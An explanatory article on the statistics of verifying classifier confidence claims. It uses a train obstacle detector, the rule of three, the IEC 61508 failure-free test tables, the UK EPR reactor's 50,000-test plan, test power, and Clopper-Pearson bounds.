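# How many labelled examples it takes to show that 99.9 or 99.99 percent confidence is deserved

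## What does it mean for 99.99 percent confidence to be right?

A machine-learning classifier is a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs, such as camera images, into classes. Most classifiers give each output a confidence, usually a percentage. This number matters most where a wrong output could injure somebody. A vehicle can act on an output when confidence is high, and slow down or hand over to another sensor or a person when it is low. A safety argument (the documented case that a system is safe enough to use) may then rely on the confidence number itself. Checking that number takes labelled examples, which are inputs whose right answers someone has established by other means.

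A hypothetical detector on a driverless train sorts each image from a forward camera into "obstacle" or "track clear". For one image, it reports "track clear" with 99.99 percent confidence. Researchers have studied similar detectors. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes safe.trAIn, a project to build a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses a similar function for freight trains. It starts from the hazard that matters here, which is that the detector signals no obstacle when there is one.

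Nobody can tell from a single image whether 99.99 percent was the right number. The track was clear or it wasn't. The number can only be right or wrong about many outputs taken together, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the idea in its simplest form: of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, one expects 80 to be correct. For the train, one expects 9,999 of every 10,000 such "track clear" outputs to be correct and one to be wrong. The probability of being right that the model attaches to an output is its *reported confidence*. A model is *calibrated* if it is right as often as its reported confidence says. In symbols, for every value c,

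P(output is right | reported confidence = c) = c.

The definition can't be tested literally, because reported confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two outputs share a value and no finite set of examples gives a frequency for each. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) goes further and proves that no test on finite data can detect miscalibration unless the true frequency changes smoothly enough as the reported confidence changes. Testers therefore pool outputs into *confidence groups*, each covering a stated range of reported confidence. For the detector, the group of interest is every "track clear" output reported at 99.99 percent confidence or above. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls the long-run share of right outputs in such a group its "true confidence". The long-run share of wrong outputs is the *error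 rate*, written p. A calibrated detector has p no higher than 0.0001 in this group.

The error rate is the share of "track clear" reports that are wrong, not the share of obstacles that the detector misses. Suppose one image in 10,000 on some line contains an obstacle. A detector that always reported "track clear" with 99.99 percent confidence would be calibrated on that line, but it would miss every obstacle. A safety argument for the train therefore also needs the share of obstacles missed, which takes a sample of obstacle images to measure, though the counting is the same for both rates.

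### Why a score near 1 is not yet a frequency

A typical neural network computes its reported confidence in the last layer. The network produces one raw value per class, and the softmax function raises e to the power of each value and divides each result by their sum. The outputs look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to 1, but this is true for any raw values, and the calculation doesn't use how often the network is right. With two classes, a gap of 4.6 between the raw values gives a score of 0.99. Doubling both values widens the gap to 9.2 and raises the score to 0.9999. If this were done for every example, all the predicted labels would stay the same, and so would the network's accuracy.

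The usual training objective rewards scores that match actual frequencies, but only on the training examples. Guo and colleagues explain that once a large network classifies nearly all of those correctly, it can reduce the objective further only by pushing its scores towards 1. They observed this in a 110-layer network trained on a standard image set. Late in training, its test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while its probabilities on the same test images got worse.

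Temperature scaling is a simple repair that divides all raw values by one constant fitted on held-out labelled examples. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. But it corrects scores in general, and one constant fitted to a few thousand examples can carry very little information about an event that happens once in 10,000. It also doesn't remove confident mistakes. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to every classifier in its study before searching for such mistakes, so that poor calibration could not explain the ones it found.

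### Two numbers called confidence

Statisticians use "confidence" differently, to mean one minus the chance that a test accepts a false claim. If a detector reports 99 percent confidence for a group of outputs, a team may want to show that at most 1 in 100 of them is wrong. The team checks 459 outputs from the group and accepts the claim only if all 459 are right. A detector with an error rate of exactly 0.01 would pass with probability 0.99^459, which is just under 0.01, and a worse detector would pass less often. The test therefore has a *statistical confidence* of 99 percent.

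The two 99 percent figures are unrelated. Reported confidence applies to the detector's outputs, while statistical confidence applies to the test, which can pass a bad detector if the sample happens to contain too few errors. If 100 teams each ran this test on a different detector, and every detector was wrong slightly more than once in 100 outputs, about one team would accept its detector by mistake. Lowering the statistical confidence to 95 percent would let the teams check fewer outputs without changing the 99 percent confidence that the detectors report.

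(Statistical confidence is also not the probability that an accepted claim is true. If every detector that arrives for testing is a bad one, every acceptance is an error, whatever percentage stands on the test.)

The literature uses separate symbols for the two. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, certify that the error rate among outputs above a score threshold is at most α, and allow a probability δ that the certificate is wrong. Here α is the *claimed limit*, 0.0001 for the train detector, and 1 − δ is the statistical confidence. Safety engineers make the same distinction. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, describe a dependability case as reasoning that supports a claim at a particular level of confidence. The terms are still easy to confuse, so *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), which bounds the error of predicted safety probabilities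 for camera-controlled systems, explains in a footnote that its result is "an interval on confidence, rather than a confidence interval".

If a test makes no allowance for sampling error, a system can pass it and still exceed the error limit. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated the common shortcut of setting the acceptance threshold as loosely as the observed error rate on 200 labelled points allows, then declaring the limit met. With a limit of 5 percent, the accepted outputs exceeded it on fresh data in 49 to 73 percent of trials, depending on how common errors were. Part of that comes from choosing the threshold and judging it on the same points. But even with a fixed threshold, a detector whose true error rate is slightly over the limit will show an observed rate under it about half the time.

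### Three claims in one sentence

"The 99.99 percent is right" can mean that the error rate of the group is at most 0.0001, that it equals 0.0001, or that it is at most 0.0001 for every kind of input, such as scenes in fog, at dusk or in a tunnel mouth. A detector can meet one of these standards and fail another, and they require very different evidence.

The claim that a detector is wrong at most once in 10,000 outputs sets only an upper limit on its error rate, so a detector that reports 99.99 percent confidence and is wrong once in a million outputs easily meets it. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) likewise call an estimate of the chance of error dependable if it is a justified upper boundary at a given statistical confidence.

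The once-in-a-million detector fails the equality claim because it is underconfident: its error rate is 100 times lower than its stated confidence implies. Equality matters when another program uses the number in a calculation, for instance to combine the camera's result with a radar's, or when needless caution stops trains that could have run. No finite test can establish exact equality, so testers can at best confine the error rate to an interval, as Park and colleagues do for each group.

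Another claim is that the error rate is within the limit for every kind of input. This can be false even when the average error rate is within the limit. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the detector's "track clear" reports at 99.99 percent or above is made in fog, that 5 percent of the reports in fog are wrong, and that all the reports outside fog are right. The error rate of the whole group is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, which is half the claimed limit of 0.0001. The at-most claim is therefore true, but in fog one report in 20 sends the train towards an obstacle.

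Real detectors behave this way. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a current object detector on a large set of road images. Over all conditions it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or about 65 percent, with almost no statistical uncertainty. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22. Twenty-two people are too few to estimate the rate in fog precisely, but 5 is far below the 14 that the pooled rate would predict. Zhou and Wang found the same pattern in detectors of AI-generated images. With a single threshold for all image generators, set to limit fakes to 20 percent of accepted images, fakes made up at most 2 percent of the accepted images for two generators and 23 to 30 percent for two others.

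Separate claims for separate conditions require more labels. Priye and colleagues worked out an easy case, with an error limit of 10 percent, a true error rate of 5 percent and an 80 percent chance of certification. One overall claim takes 179 examples, while 50 separate groups take 450 each, or 22,500 in total. Someone also has to list the conditions beforehand. "Every kind of input" cannot mean every single input, because a single image has no error rate to bound.

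A safety argument usually needs the at-most claim and seldom needs equality, because hazard analysis sets upper limits and doing better than a limit does no harm. Gleirscher and colleagues, for example, set the tolerable rate of their hazard at 10^-7 per hour. Where the hazard analysis singles out conditions such as fog, the average alone is not enough, and the argument needs a separate at-most claim for each condition. A train that enters a fog bank stays in it for many images, and the detector's record in sunshine does not protect its passengers there.

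### Counting errors that hardly ever happen

To test the at-most claim, a team draws n outputs at random from the confidence group under the *operational distribution*, the mix of inputs that the system meets in use, and establishes whether each output was right. The randomness comes from which images the line presents. The detector need not be random, and a finished network normally gives the same output every time for the same image. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines its basic quantity the same way, as the probability that the next input drawn from operation gets a wrong label. It presents this as the counterpart of the probability of failure on demand, a long-established engineering measure of the chance that a protection system fails when called upon.

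If the draws are independent and each is wrong with probability p, the number of wrong outputs follows the binomial distribution:

P(k wrong among n) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

This formula holds even when error rates differ between conditions, as long as every example is drawn independently from the full mix, fog included. The number of errors is then binomial, with the pooled error rate as p. The formula would not hold for neighbouring frames from one journey or a sample taken only in summer.

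For rare errors there is a simpler form. Write λ = np for the expected number of errors. The chance of none is (1 − λ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λ) as n grows with λ held fixed. The chance of k + 1 errors divided by the chance of k errors is (n − k)/(k + 1) × p/(1 − p), which approaches λ/(k + 1). Starting from zero errors and multiplying up gives the Poisson distribution:

P(k wrong) ≈ e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

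The Poisson approximation depends only on the expected number of errors. A test of 1,000 outputs at an error rate of 0.001 and a test of 10,000 at 0.0001 both have one expected error, so the probability of seeing any given number of errors is almost the same in each. The approximation is very accurate in this range. For 1,000 outputs at an error rate of 0.0001, the exact chance of no errors is 0.90483, and the Poisson value is 0.90484.

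If the detector reported 80 percent confidence on 1,000 labelled outputs and were calibrated, about 200 of them would be wrong, give or take 25, and the team would know the error rate to within two or three percentage points. If it reported 99.99 percent on the same outputs and were calibrated, the expected number of errors would be 0.1, and the team would see no errors about nine times out of ten. But the team would quite often see no errors from a much worse detector too.

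| True error rate | Expected errors in 1,000 outputs | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 99.0 percent |
| 0.0001 (the claimed limit) | 0.1 | 90.5 percent |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 60.6 percent |
| 0.001 | 1 | 36.8 percent |
| 0.003 | 3 | 5.0 percent |

A detector that is wrong ten times as often as the claimed limit still has a more than one-in-three chance of producing 1,000 outputs without an error. A detector at the limit is only about two and a half times as likely to do so. An error-free run of that length is therefore some evidence that the detector meets the limit, but not much to rely on when running a train.

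A single error in 1,000 outputs is not enough to show that 99.99 percent confidence is undeserved. The observed error rate in a test of that size can only be a multiple of 0.001, so one error puts it at ten times the claimed limit of 0.0001. Yet a detector whose true error rate is exactly at the limit will make at least one error in about 10 percent of such tests.

Showing that the error rate equals 0.0001 takes far more labelled outputs than showing that it is at most 0.0001. The count of rare errors varies by roughly the square root of its expected value, so estimating the error rate to within 10 percent of its true value, at 95 percent statistical confidence, takes about 384 expected errors. At an error rate of 0.0001, that means 3.84 million labelled outputs. The at-most claim can be supported by a run without errors, though the run must still be long. Gleirscher and colleagues considered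 plain random sampling for the small error probabilities of their own detector, but rejected it because the sample would have to be very large, and looked for a different statistical test.

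## How many examples without a single error are enough?

Checking 10,000 "track clear" reports without finding an error is not enough to show that the train detector is wrong at most once in 10,000 such reports. A detector with an error rate of exactly 0.0001 has a probability of 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent, of making no errors in 10,000 reports, so the test gives a statistical confidence of only 63 percent. A detector with twice that error rate would still pass about 14 percent of the time.

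To find a sufficient number n, let p stand for the claimed limit and δ, as before, for the chance of accepting a false claim. As in the earlier test of 459 outputs, a detector exactly at the limit passes with probability (1 − p)^n. The team therefore needs an n for which

(1 − p)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(δ). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it turns the inequality round:

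n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 0.0001 and a δ of 0.05, this is −2.99573 divided by −0.000100005, or 29,955.8. The team has to check 29,956 outputs and find all of them right.

| Reported confidence | Claimed limit | Error-free examples at 95 percent statistical confidence | Error-free examples at 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
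| 99.99 percent | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Each further nine in the reported confidence multiplies the number of examples by ten. Raising the statistical confidence takes far fewer additional examples, because δ enters the formula through its logarithm. Raising it from 95 to 99 percent cuts the chance of accepting a false claim to a fifth and takes only 54 percent more examples. For the train detector, 99.9 percent statistical confidence takes 69,075 examples.

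No analysis of the same kind of test can work with fewer examples. With a smaller n, a detector whose error rate is right at the limit has more than a δ chance of a perfect result, so even a perfect result isn't enough to accept the claim. Only other evidence, or another way of choosing the examples, could reduce the number. The table doesn't show the pass probability, which is the chance that a good detector makes no errors in a run of this length.

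Only outputs in the confidence group count towards n. The detector reports its confidence before anyone labels the image, so the team can run it on unlabelled images and label only those where it reports "track clear" at 99.99 percent or above. If 60 percent of the images produce such a report, the team needs about 50,000 images but only 29,956 labels.

### The rule of three

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so the formula for 95 percent statistical confidence simplifies to n ≈ 3/p. Equivalently, after n examples without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 percent statistical confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

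After n examples without an error, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The shortcut, 3/n, is always slightly higher, so it is conservative. After 30 examples, the exact bound is 0.095 and the shortcut gives 0.1. After 1,000, they are 0.00299 and 0.003, a difference too small to affect a safety argument.

The rule became known through medicine. In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, about what can be concluded when a feared event does not occur in a limited number of patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations in "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995). Keyhole surgery was booming at the time, and they noted that surgeons were claiming series with no deaths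 or even no complications.

The sample behind such a claim is often small. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moves low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack to ordinary beds without heart monitors. None of the first 100 patients has a cardiac arrest. By the rule of three, the hospital can rule out a risk above 3 percent, but not a risk of 1 or 2 percent, which might well be too high for patients without monitors.

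Treating an observed zero as a true zero can also make a later calculation badly wrong. *The First Positive* considers a diagnostic test with no false positives in 13,000 tries, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the false-positive rate really is zero, everyone with a positive result has the condition. If the rate is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9 percent of them do, because false positives among healthy people outnumber real cases. Under the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, which lowers the figure to 1.7 percent.

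Using the upper bound as a best estimate can also mislead. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, deliberately cautious bounds may backfire in further calculations, and it is better to be candid and use all the available information about the rate. In the diagnostic example, a doctor who set the false-positive rate at its upper bound might dismiss a positive result that deserved a second look. The bound is the right number for the at-most claim, since the team only wants to know whether the detector stays within its limit. A railway should not use it to forecast next year's number of wrong reports.

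### The highest confidence that a clean sample can support

The rule also gives the highest reported confidence that a fixed number of labelled examples can support. If all n outputs are right, this is about 1 − 3/n at 95 percent statistical confidence, or 1 − 4.6/n at 99 percent. The table applies this to three test sets. The first has 1,000 examples, a common size for projects that label their own data. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, has 14,042 test questions, and the validation set of ImageNet, an image collection, has 50,000 pictures.

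| Outputs, all of them right | Highest supported level at 95 percent statistical confidence | Highest supported level at 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.700 percent | 99.540 percent |
| 14,042 | 99.978 percent | 99.967 percent |
| 50,000 | 99.994 percent | 99.990 percent |

The percentages are exact values, rounded down. A perfect score on 1,000 examples is not enough to support even 99.9 percent. A perfect score on 14,042 is more than enough for 99.9 percent but far from enough for 99.99. Only the set of 50,000 is large enough for 99.99 percent, and at 99 percent statistical confidence it exceeds the required number by fewer than 4,000 examples.

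These figures are best cases, because they assume that the classifier reports the confidence being tested on every item in the set. If it reports 99.99 percent or more on only 20,000 of the 50,000 pictures and gets all of those right, the accuracy supported at 95 percent statistical confidence drops to 99.985 percent, because the other 30,000 pictures provide no evidence for the claim.

Forensic scientists face the same limit. They express the strength of a match, for instance between two voice recordings, as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of a match this close if both recordings come from the same person, divided by its probability if they come from different people. Suppose a laboratory has compared 1,000 pairs of recordings from different people, and none matched this closely. By the rule of three, recordings from different people might still match this closely up to 3 times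 in 1,000. Even if recordings from the same person always match this closely, the data support a ratio of no more than about 333.

Software that fits a smooth curve to the laboratory's scores may still report a ratio of a million, because the curve continues past the last data point. Some forensic scientists therefore cap the ratio they report at the highest value their data support, an approach Vergeer and others set out in 2016. A team could cap a detector's confidence in the same way. After 1,000 labelled outputs without an error, its software would report 99.7 percent for every output in the group, whatever the softmax gave, until someone labelled more.

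### The same numbers in a safety standard

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses this arithmetic in a table in Annex D of Part 7. The table lists how long a failure-free history existing software should have to qualify for each of the four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Daniels and Tudor (2022) reprint the table in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, although they reject the statistical treatment of software behind it. They also point out that the annex is informative, so compliance with the standard doesn't require following it.

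Part of the table concerns systems that act only when something calls on them, such as an emergency shutdown.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands at 95 percent | Failure-free demands at 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 300 | 460 |

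The counts are based on the strictest failure rate in each band. A SIL 3 system may fail as often as once in 1,000 demands, and 4,603 demands without a failure would show, at 99 percent statistical confidence, that it fails no more often than that. Annex D lists 46,000, which is 4.6 divided by 0.0001, the strictest rate in the SIL 3 band. A claim of 99.99 percent therefore corresponds to the SIL 3 row, though the same error rate is also the most lenient limit for SIL 4.

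The rest of the table covers systems that work continuously, for which engineers count hours instead of demands. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−rt). Showing that the rate is no higher than r therefore takes 3/r failure-free hours at 95 percent statistical confidence, or 4.6/r at 99 percent. For SIL 4, with r at 10^-9, that is 3 billion or 4.6 billion hours. Demonstrating the tolerable hazard rate that Gleirscher and colleagues set for their freight train, 10^-7 per hour, would take 30 million hours at 95 percent, or about 3,400 years of continuous running for one train.

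For SIL 1 in continuous operation, the reprint lists 3 million hours at 95 percent statistical confidence but only 460,000 hours at 99 percent. The second figure must be wrong, because higher statistical confidence always takes a longer run. Going by the pattern in the other rows, it should be 4.6 million hours. Anyone who relies on that row should check it against the standard.

### 50,000 tests for a reactor

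British regulators and two French companies, EDF and AREVA, argued for some years over a reliability claim for the UK EPR, a nuclear reactor design the companies had submitted for approval. The reactor's protection system is a set of computers that shuts it down or starts other safety equipment when the plant's sensors indicate a fault. The companies at first claimed a probability of failure on demand of 10^-5 for the parts that the system's functions share. In the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the inspector gave the opinion that this would be very difficult, if not impossible, to substantiate. By the formula, it would take about 460,000 tests without a failure at 99 percent statistical confidence. The companies lowered the claim to 10^-4 and added a backup system that contains no computers.

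The companies then proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and offered a research project on whether a simulator could run 50,000. In *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation still expected 50,000 tests and asked the companies to work out how many they could reasonably perform. It also expected them to test the final version of the software.

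The formula shows why the regulator did not change its position. If all 5,000 tests succeed, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.00092 at 99 percent statistical confidence, about nine times the claimed 0.0001. A system that failed five times as often as claimed would still have an 8 percent chance of passing every test. With 50,000 successful tests, the upper bound is 0.000092, just below the claimed figure, and that same system would have practically no chance of passing them all.

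Each test takes time, partly because the tests must be kept independent. EDF and AREVA's *Resolution Plan for GI-UKEPR-CI-02* (2011) proposed feeding the system a simulated plant fault, waiting for it to trigger the right safety action, and then letting it settle before the next test. Digital filters in the system retain traces of earlier signals, so a test that started too soon might depend on the one before it. The companies committed to estimating the cost, time and difficulty of going from 5,000 tests to 50,000.

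They ended up accepting the regulator's number. In EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report for the design, they proposed 50,000 tests on the final software release, to show with 99 percent confidence that the system meets the 10^-4 claim. The regulator approved the plan in March 2013. The protection system has four divisions, which process signals in parallel and vote on what to do, and the companies planned to divide the tests between them as follows:

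- 46,500 statistical tests on equipment configured as one of the divisions
- 500 statistical tests on each of the other three configurations
- 500 tests on each of the four, aimed at functions that not all divisions have

The 46,500 tests on one division are just above the 46,050 that the formula gives. The 500 tests on each of the other three divisions bound the probability of failure only at about 1 in 109, so the 10^-4 claim for those divisions must rest on their similarity to the one tested 46,500 times. The last 2,000 tests target particular functions instead of sampling demands at random, and the regulator did not count them among the 48,000 statistical tests. For another of the reactor's systems, with a claim of only 10^-2, EDF and AREVA planned 500 tests, slightly more than the 459 that the formula gives.

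The Office for Nuclear Regulation also wanted the tests finished before the reactor raised power. Even with the number of tests agreed, its technical contractor listed two open points that no formula for n could address. The companies still had to show that the supplier of the test equipment was independent of the builder of the protection system, and that the tests would cover the full range of demands the reactor could place on that system.

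The plan was still 50,000 tests at 99 percent confidence in a 2017 safety report for Hinkley Point C, the English power station for which EDF chose this reactor. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* quotes that report and mentions similar plans for two other reactor designs. An inspector from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2024) found the preparations for functional testing of the second version of the Hinkley Point C protection system adequate. The 50,000 tests cannot start until the software is final.

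Researchers at Bristol, who developed much of the method, say the hard part was building random models of what a reactor might do to the system and turning these into tests that amount to a random sample, not the statistical inference. A camera on a train presents the same difficulty, because its tests must represent the distribution of scenes it will meet in operation.

### Three thousand runs per device

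EDF's British company also applies the method to smaller devices, usually with weaker claims (Kuball 2024, *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*).

One example is a chain of two devices for detecting a break in a reactor component. A detector should signal when a strain reading changes by more than 60 units within 7 seconds, and an annunciator should then raise the alarm. The whole chain had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 100.

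EDF had no facility to run many tests on the whole chain, so its engineers set a stricter target for each of the two devices and tested them separately, with about 3,000 random tests each. At roughly a minute per test, testing one device takes about 50 hours. If all 3,000 tests succeed, that device's probability of failure is at most 0.001 at 95 percent statistical confidence, or about 0.0015 at 99 percent. The chain fails only if at least one device fails, so its probability of failure is at most the sum of the two 99 percent bounds, about 0.003, which is well inside the limit. The combined statistical confidence is at least 98 percent, rather than 99, because either test could have accepted a bad device.

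In its first run, the detector failed to signal some strains that rose only just fast enough to require an alarm. The engineers traced the fault to an undocumented feature that rounds the device's time window down to the nearest 5 seconds. A strain that gains 60 units in 7 seconds gains only about 43 in 5. They reconfigured the detector to allow for the rounding, and it passed every test in a fresh set.

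The annunciator took longer than expected to respond and to restart after a power loss. The engineers discussed the delays with the manufacturer, accepted them and added them to the operating instructions. Whether a test is error-free therefore depends on what counts as an error, and a team that decides this after seeing the results can make almost any test appear error-free.

Even modest claims take a lot of work. Kuball describes tests showing that a set of relays that protect electric motors had a probability of failure below 1 in 100. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six more. Kuball puts the cost of the testing at £50,000 to £70,000.

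EDF's engineers needed new tests for the strain detector because the earlier ones applied to a device with different settings. Daniels and Tudor set a general rule that the count starts again from zero after any failure or change to the software, unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier data. EDF and AREVA expected this problem with the reactor and planned to develop a qualitative argument for running fewer tests on later versions of its software.

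If developers retrain a train detector every few months, each version needs its own 29,956 outputs without an error. They can test the new version on the old labelled images, provided that nobody used those images to find or correct the old version's mistakes. But the new version will also report 99.99 percent confidence on images where the old one did not, and somebody still has to label those.

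## What if errors occur, and will a good model pass?

A test that allows no errors fails many good models. Suppose a team claims 99.9 percent for its detector, which means an error rate of at most 0.001, and the true rate is half that, 0.0005. The probability that the detector makes no errors on the required 2,995 outputs is 0.9995^2,995, or 22 percent. The team would fail to support its true claim in almost four out of five such tests.

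This *pass probability*, which statisticians call power, rises as the model's true error rate falls. For the error-free test of a 0.001 limit it looks like this:

| True error rate | Compared with the limit | Pass probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | at the limit | 5 percent |
| 0.0005 | 2 times better | 22 percent |
| 0.0002 | 5 times better | 55 percent |
| 0.0001 | 10 times better | 74 percent |
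| 0.00005 | 20 times better | 86 percent |
| 0.000017 | 58 times better | 95 percent |

For a 99.99 percent claim tested on 29,956 outputs, the pass probabilities stay the same and every error rate in the table is a tenth as large. A model whose error rate is 1/m of the limit passes with probability of about 0.05^(1/m).

A different test design can't raise the 5 percent in the first row. A test at 95 percent statistical confidence has to fail a model slightly above the limit at least 95 percent of the time, and no finite sample can separate an error rate of 0.001 from one of 0.0010001. So a model that is right exactly 99.9 percent of the time can almost never be shown to deserve 99.9 percent confidence. The team needs a margin, which it can get by building a better model or claiming less. A detector that is wrong once in 10,000 outputs is very unlikely to pass a test for 99.99 percent, but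 it has a fairly good chance of passing one for 99.9 percent.

DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, tells weapons programmes to plan a test by plotting the probability of passing against true reliability. It calls the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer risk. The office sets no default for either and wants each programme to justify its choice. For a detector on a train, the two risks are hard to weigh against each other, because accepting a bad detector may kill somebody, while rejecting a good one wastes time and money. But a team that ignores the producer risk may well spend months labelling images for a test that its detector, even if good, was likely to fail.

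### Tests that allow errors

A longer test can tolerate a few errors without becoming any easier for a bad model. The team picks the number of errors it will allow, k, and then makes n large enough that a model at the limit would rarely do so well:

P(k or fewer wrong among n, if p is at the limit) ≤ δ.

If one error is allowed, the Poisson formula gives the condition e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05, where λ is the number of outputs, n, times the limit. The solution is λ ≈ 4.744, so a limit of 0.001 requires 4,744 outputs.

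| Errors allowed | n × limit | Outputs for a 0.001 limit | Pass probability if 2 times better | Pass probability if 10 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2,995 | 22 percent | 74 percent |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4,744 | 31 percent | 92 percent |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6,296 | 39 percent | 97 percent |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7,754 | 46 percent | 99 percent |
| 5 | 10.51 | 10,513 | 57 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 17 | 25.50 | 25,500 | 90 percent | practically 100 percent |

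A model whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing each of these tests. The second row suits a team that expects its detector's error rate to be a tenth of the limit. At a true error rate of 0.0001, the team can expect 0.47 errors in 4,744 outputs, and the chance of at most one error is e^(−0.4744) × 1.4744, or 92 percent. If the detector's error rate is half the limit, the team needs about 25,500 outputs and must allow up to 17 errors to have a 90 percent chance of passing. For 99.99 percent, the two tests need about 47,400 and 255,000 labelled outputs.

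The number of labelled examples needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the limit, roughly with the inverse square of the gap between them. A detector with an error rate of 0.0008 would need about 200,000 labelled outputs to pass a test of the 0.001 limit nine times out of ten. Improving the detector is probably cheaper than labelling that many outputs.

An example in the Pentagon guidance follows the same pattern. At a consumer risk of 10 percent, a test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles and has a producer risk of 58 percent. Allowing five failures lengthens the test to 18,550 miles and lowers the producer risk to 32 percent. These figures fit a system that must average 2,000 miles between failures and averages 4,000. Even though it is twice as good as required, such a system would fail the longer test about one time in three.

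A safety test can allow some errors, because a claim of 99.9 percent means that about one output in 1,000 may be wrong. A model with exactly that error rate is just as likely to fail a test that allows 17 errors in 25,500 outputs as it is to fail the error-free test. The team still has to check where the errors happened, in case all 17 were in fog.

### Bounds for a handful of errors

The same calculation run backwards gives an upper bound on the error rate when a test has errors. For k errors in n outputs, the bound is the error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is δ. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and with no errors it reduces to the formula for the error-free test. One error in 2,995 outputs gives an upper bound of 0.00158, and three give 0.00259. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) computes the bound as a quantile of the beta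 distribution, which any statistics package can calculate. The upper bound here is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

Most software reports a two-sided interval that splits the 5 percent equally between its two ends, so the upper end has a statistical confidence of 97.5 percent. A team that reads its bound from such an interval needs 3,688 outputs without an error, instead of the 2,995 needed for a one-sided 95 percent bound. The larger number is safe, but the extra outputs are unnecessary if the safety argument only claims that the error rate is at most a given value.

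Other common intervals are less safe when errors are rare. The standard textbook interval takes the observed error rate and adds a multiple of its estimated standard error. With no errors, both are zero, and so is the upper bound. With one error in 2,645 outputs, the 95 percent upper bound is 0.001, although a model with a true error rate of 0.001 makes at most one error in that many outputs 26 percent of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies these intervals for large samples.) For error rates near 0.001, that threshold is far too low, because the approximation's accuracy depends on the expected number of errors, not on the number of examples.

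Bootstrap intervals, which software obtains by resampling the data many times, also fail when the sample contains no errors, because resampling 2,995 right outputs always gives 2,995 right outputs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares four formulas and three bootstraps by simulation. One of the bootstraps adds artificial counts to the data to correct intervals that would otherwise miss the true value too often in small samples with high scores.

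Wilson's interval is a better approximation and a popular one. Its one-sided 95 percent bound reaches 0.001 after 2,703 outputs without an error, but a model with a true error rate of 0.001 produces such a run 6.7 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. *Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution* (2025) proposes an alternative and finds it more reliable than Wilson's at 90 percent confidence for samples of about ten with rates near zero. With moderately large samples and rates away from the extremes, the two perform much alike. Neither result gives a safety team much reason to switch from Clopper and Pearson's bound, which has at least the stated confidence at every sample size and error rate and needs only 292 more labels than Wilson's in this example. It can be wider than necessary, but for a safety claim that is better than being too narrow.

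If some errors matter more than others, a team can score them by severity instead of just counting them. It might score a missed person as 1, a missed branch as 0.2 and a correct output as 0, then set a limit on the average score. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) recommends the Gaffke interval for such averages. The interval's guarantee also holds at every sample size, and when the only scores are 0 and 1, it is the same as the Clopper-Pearson interval.

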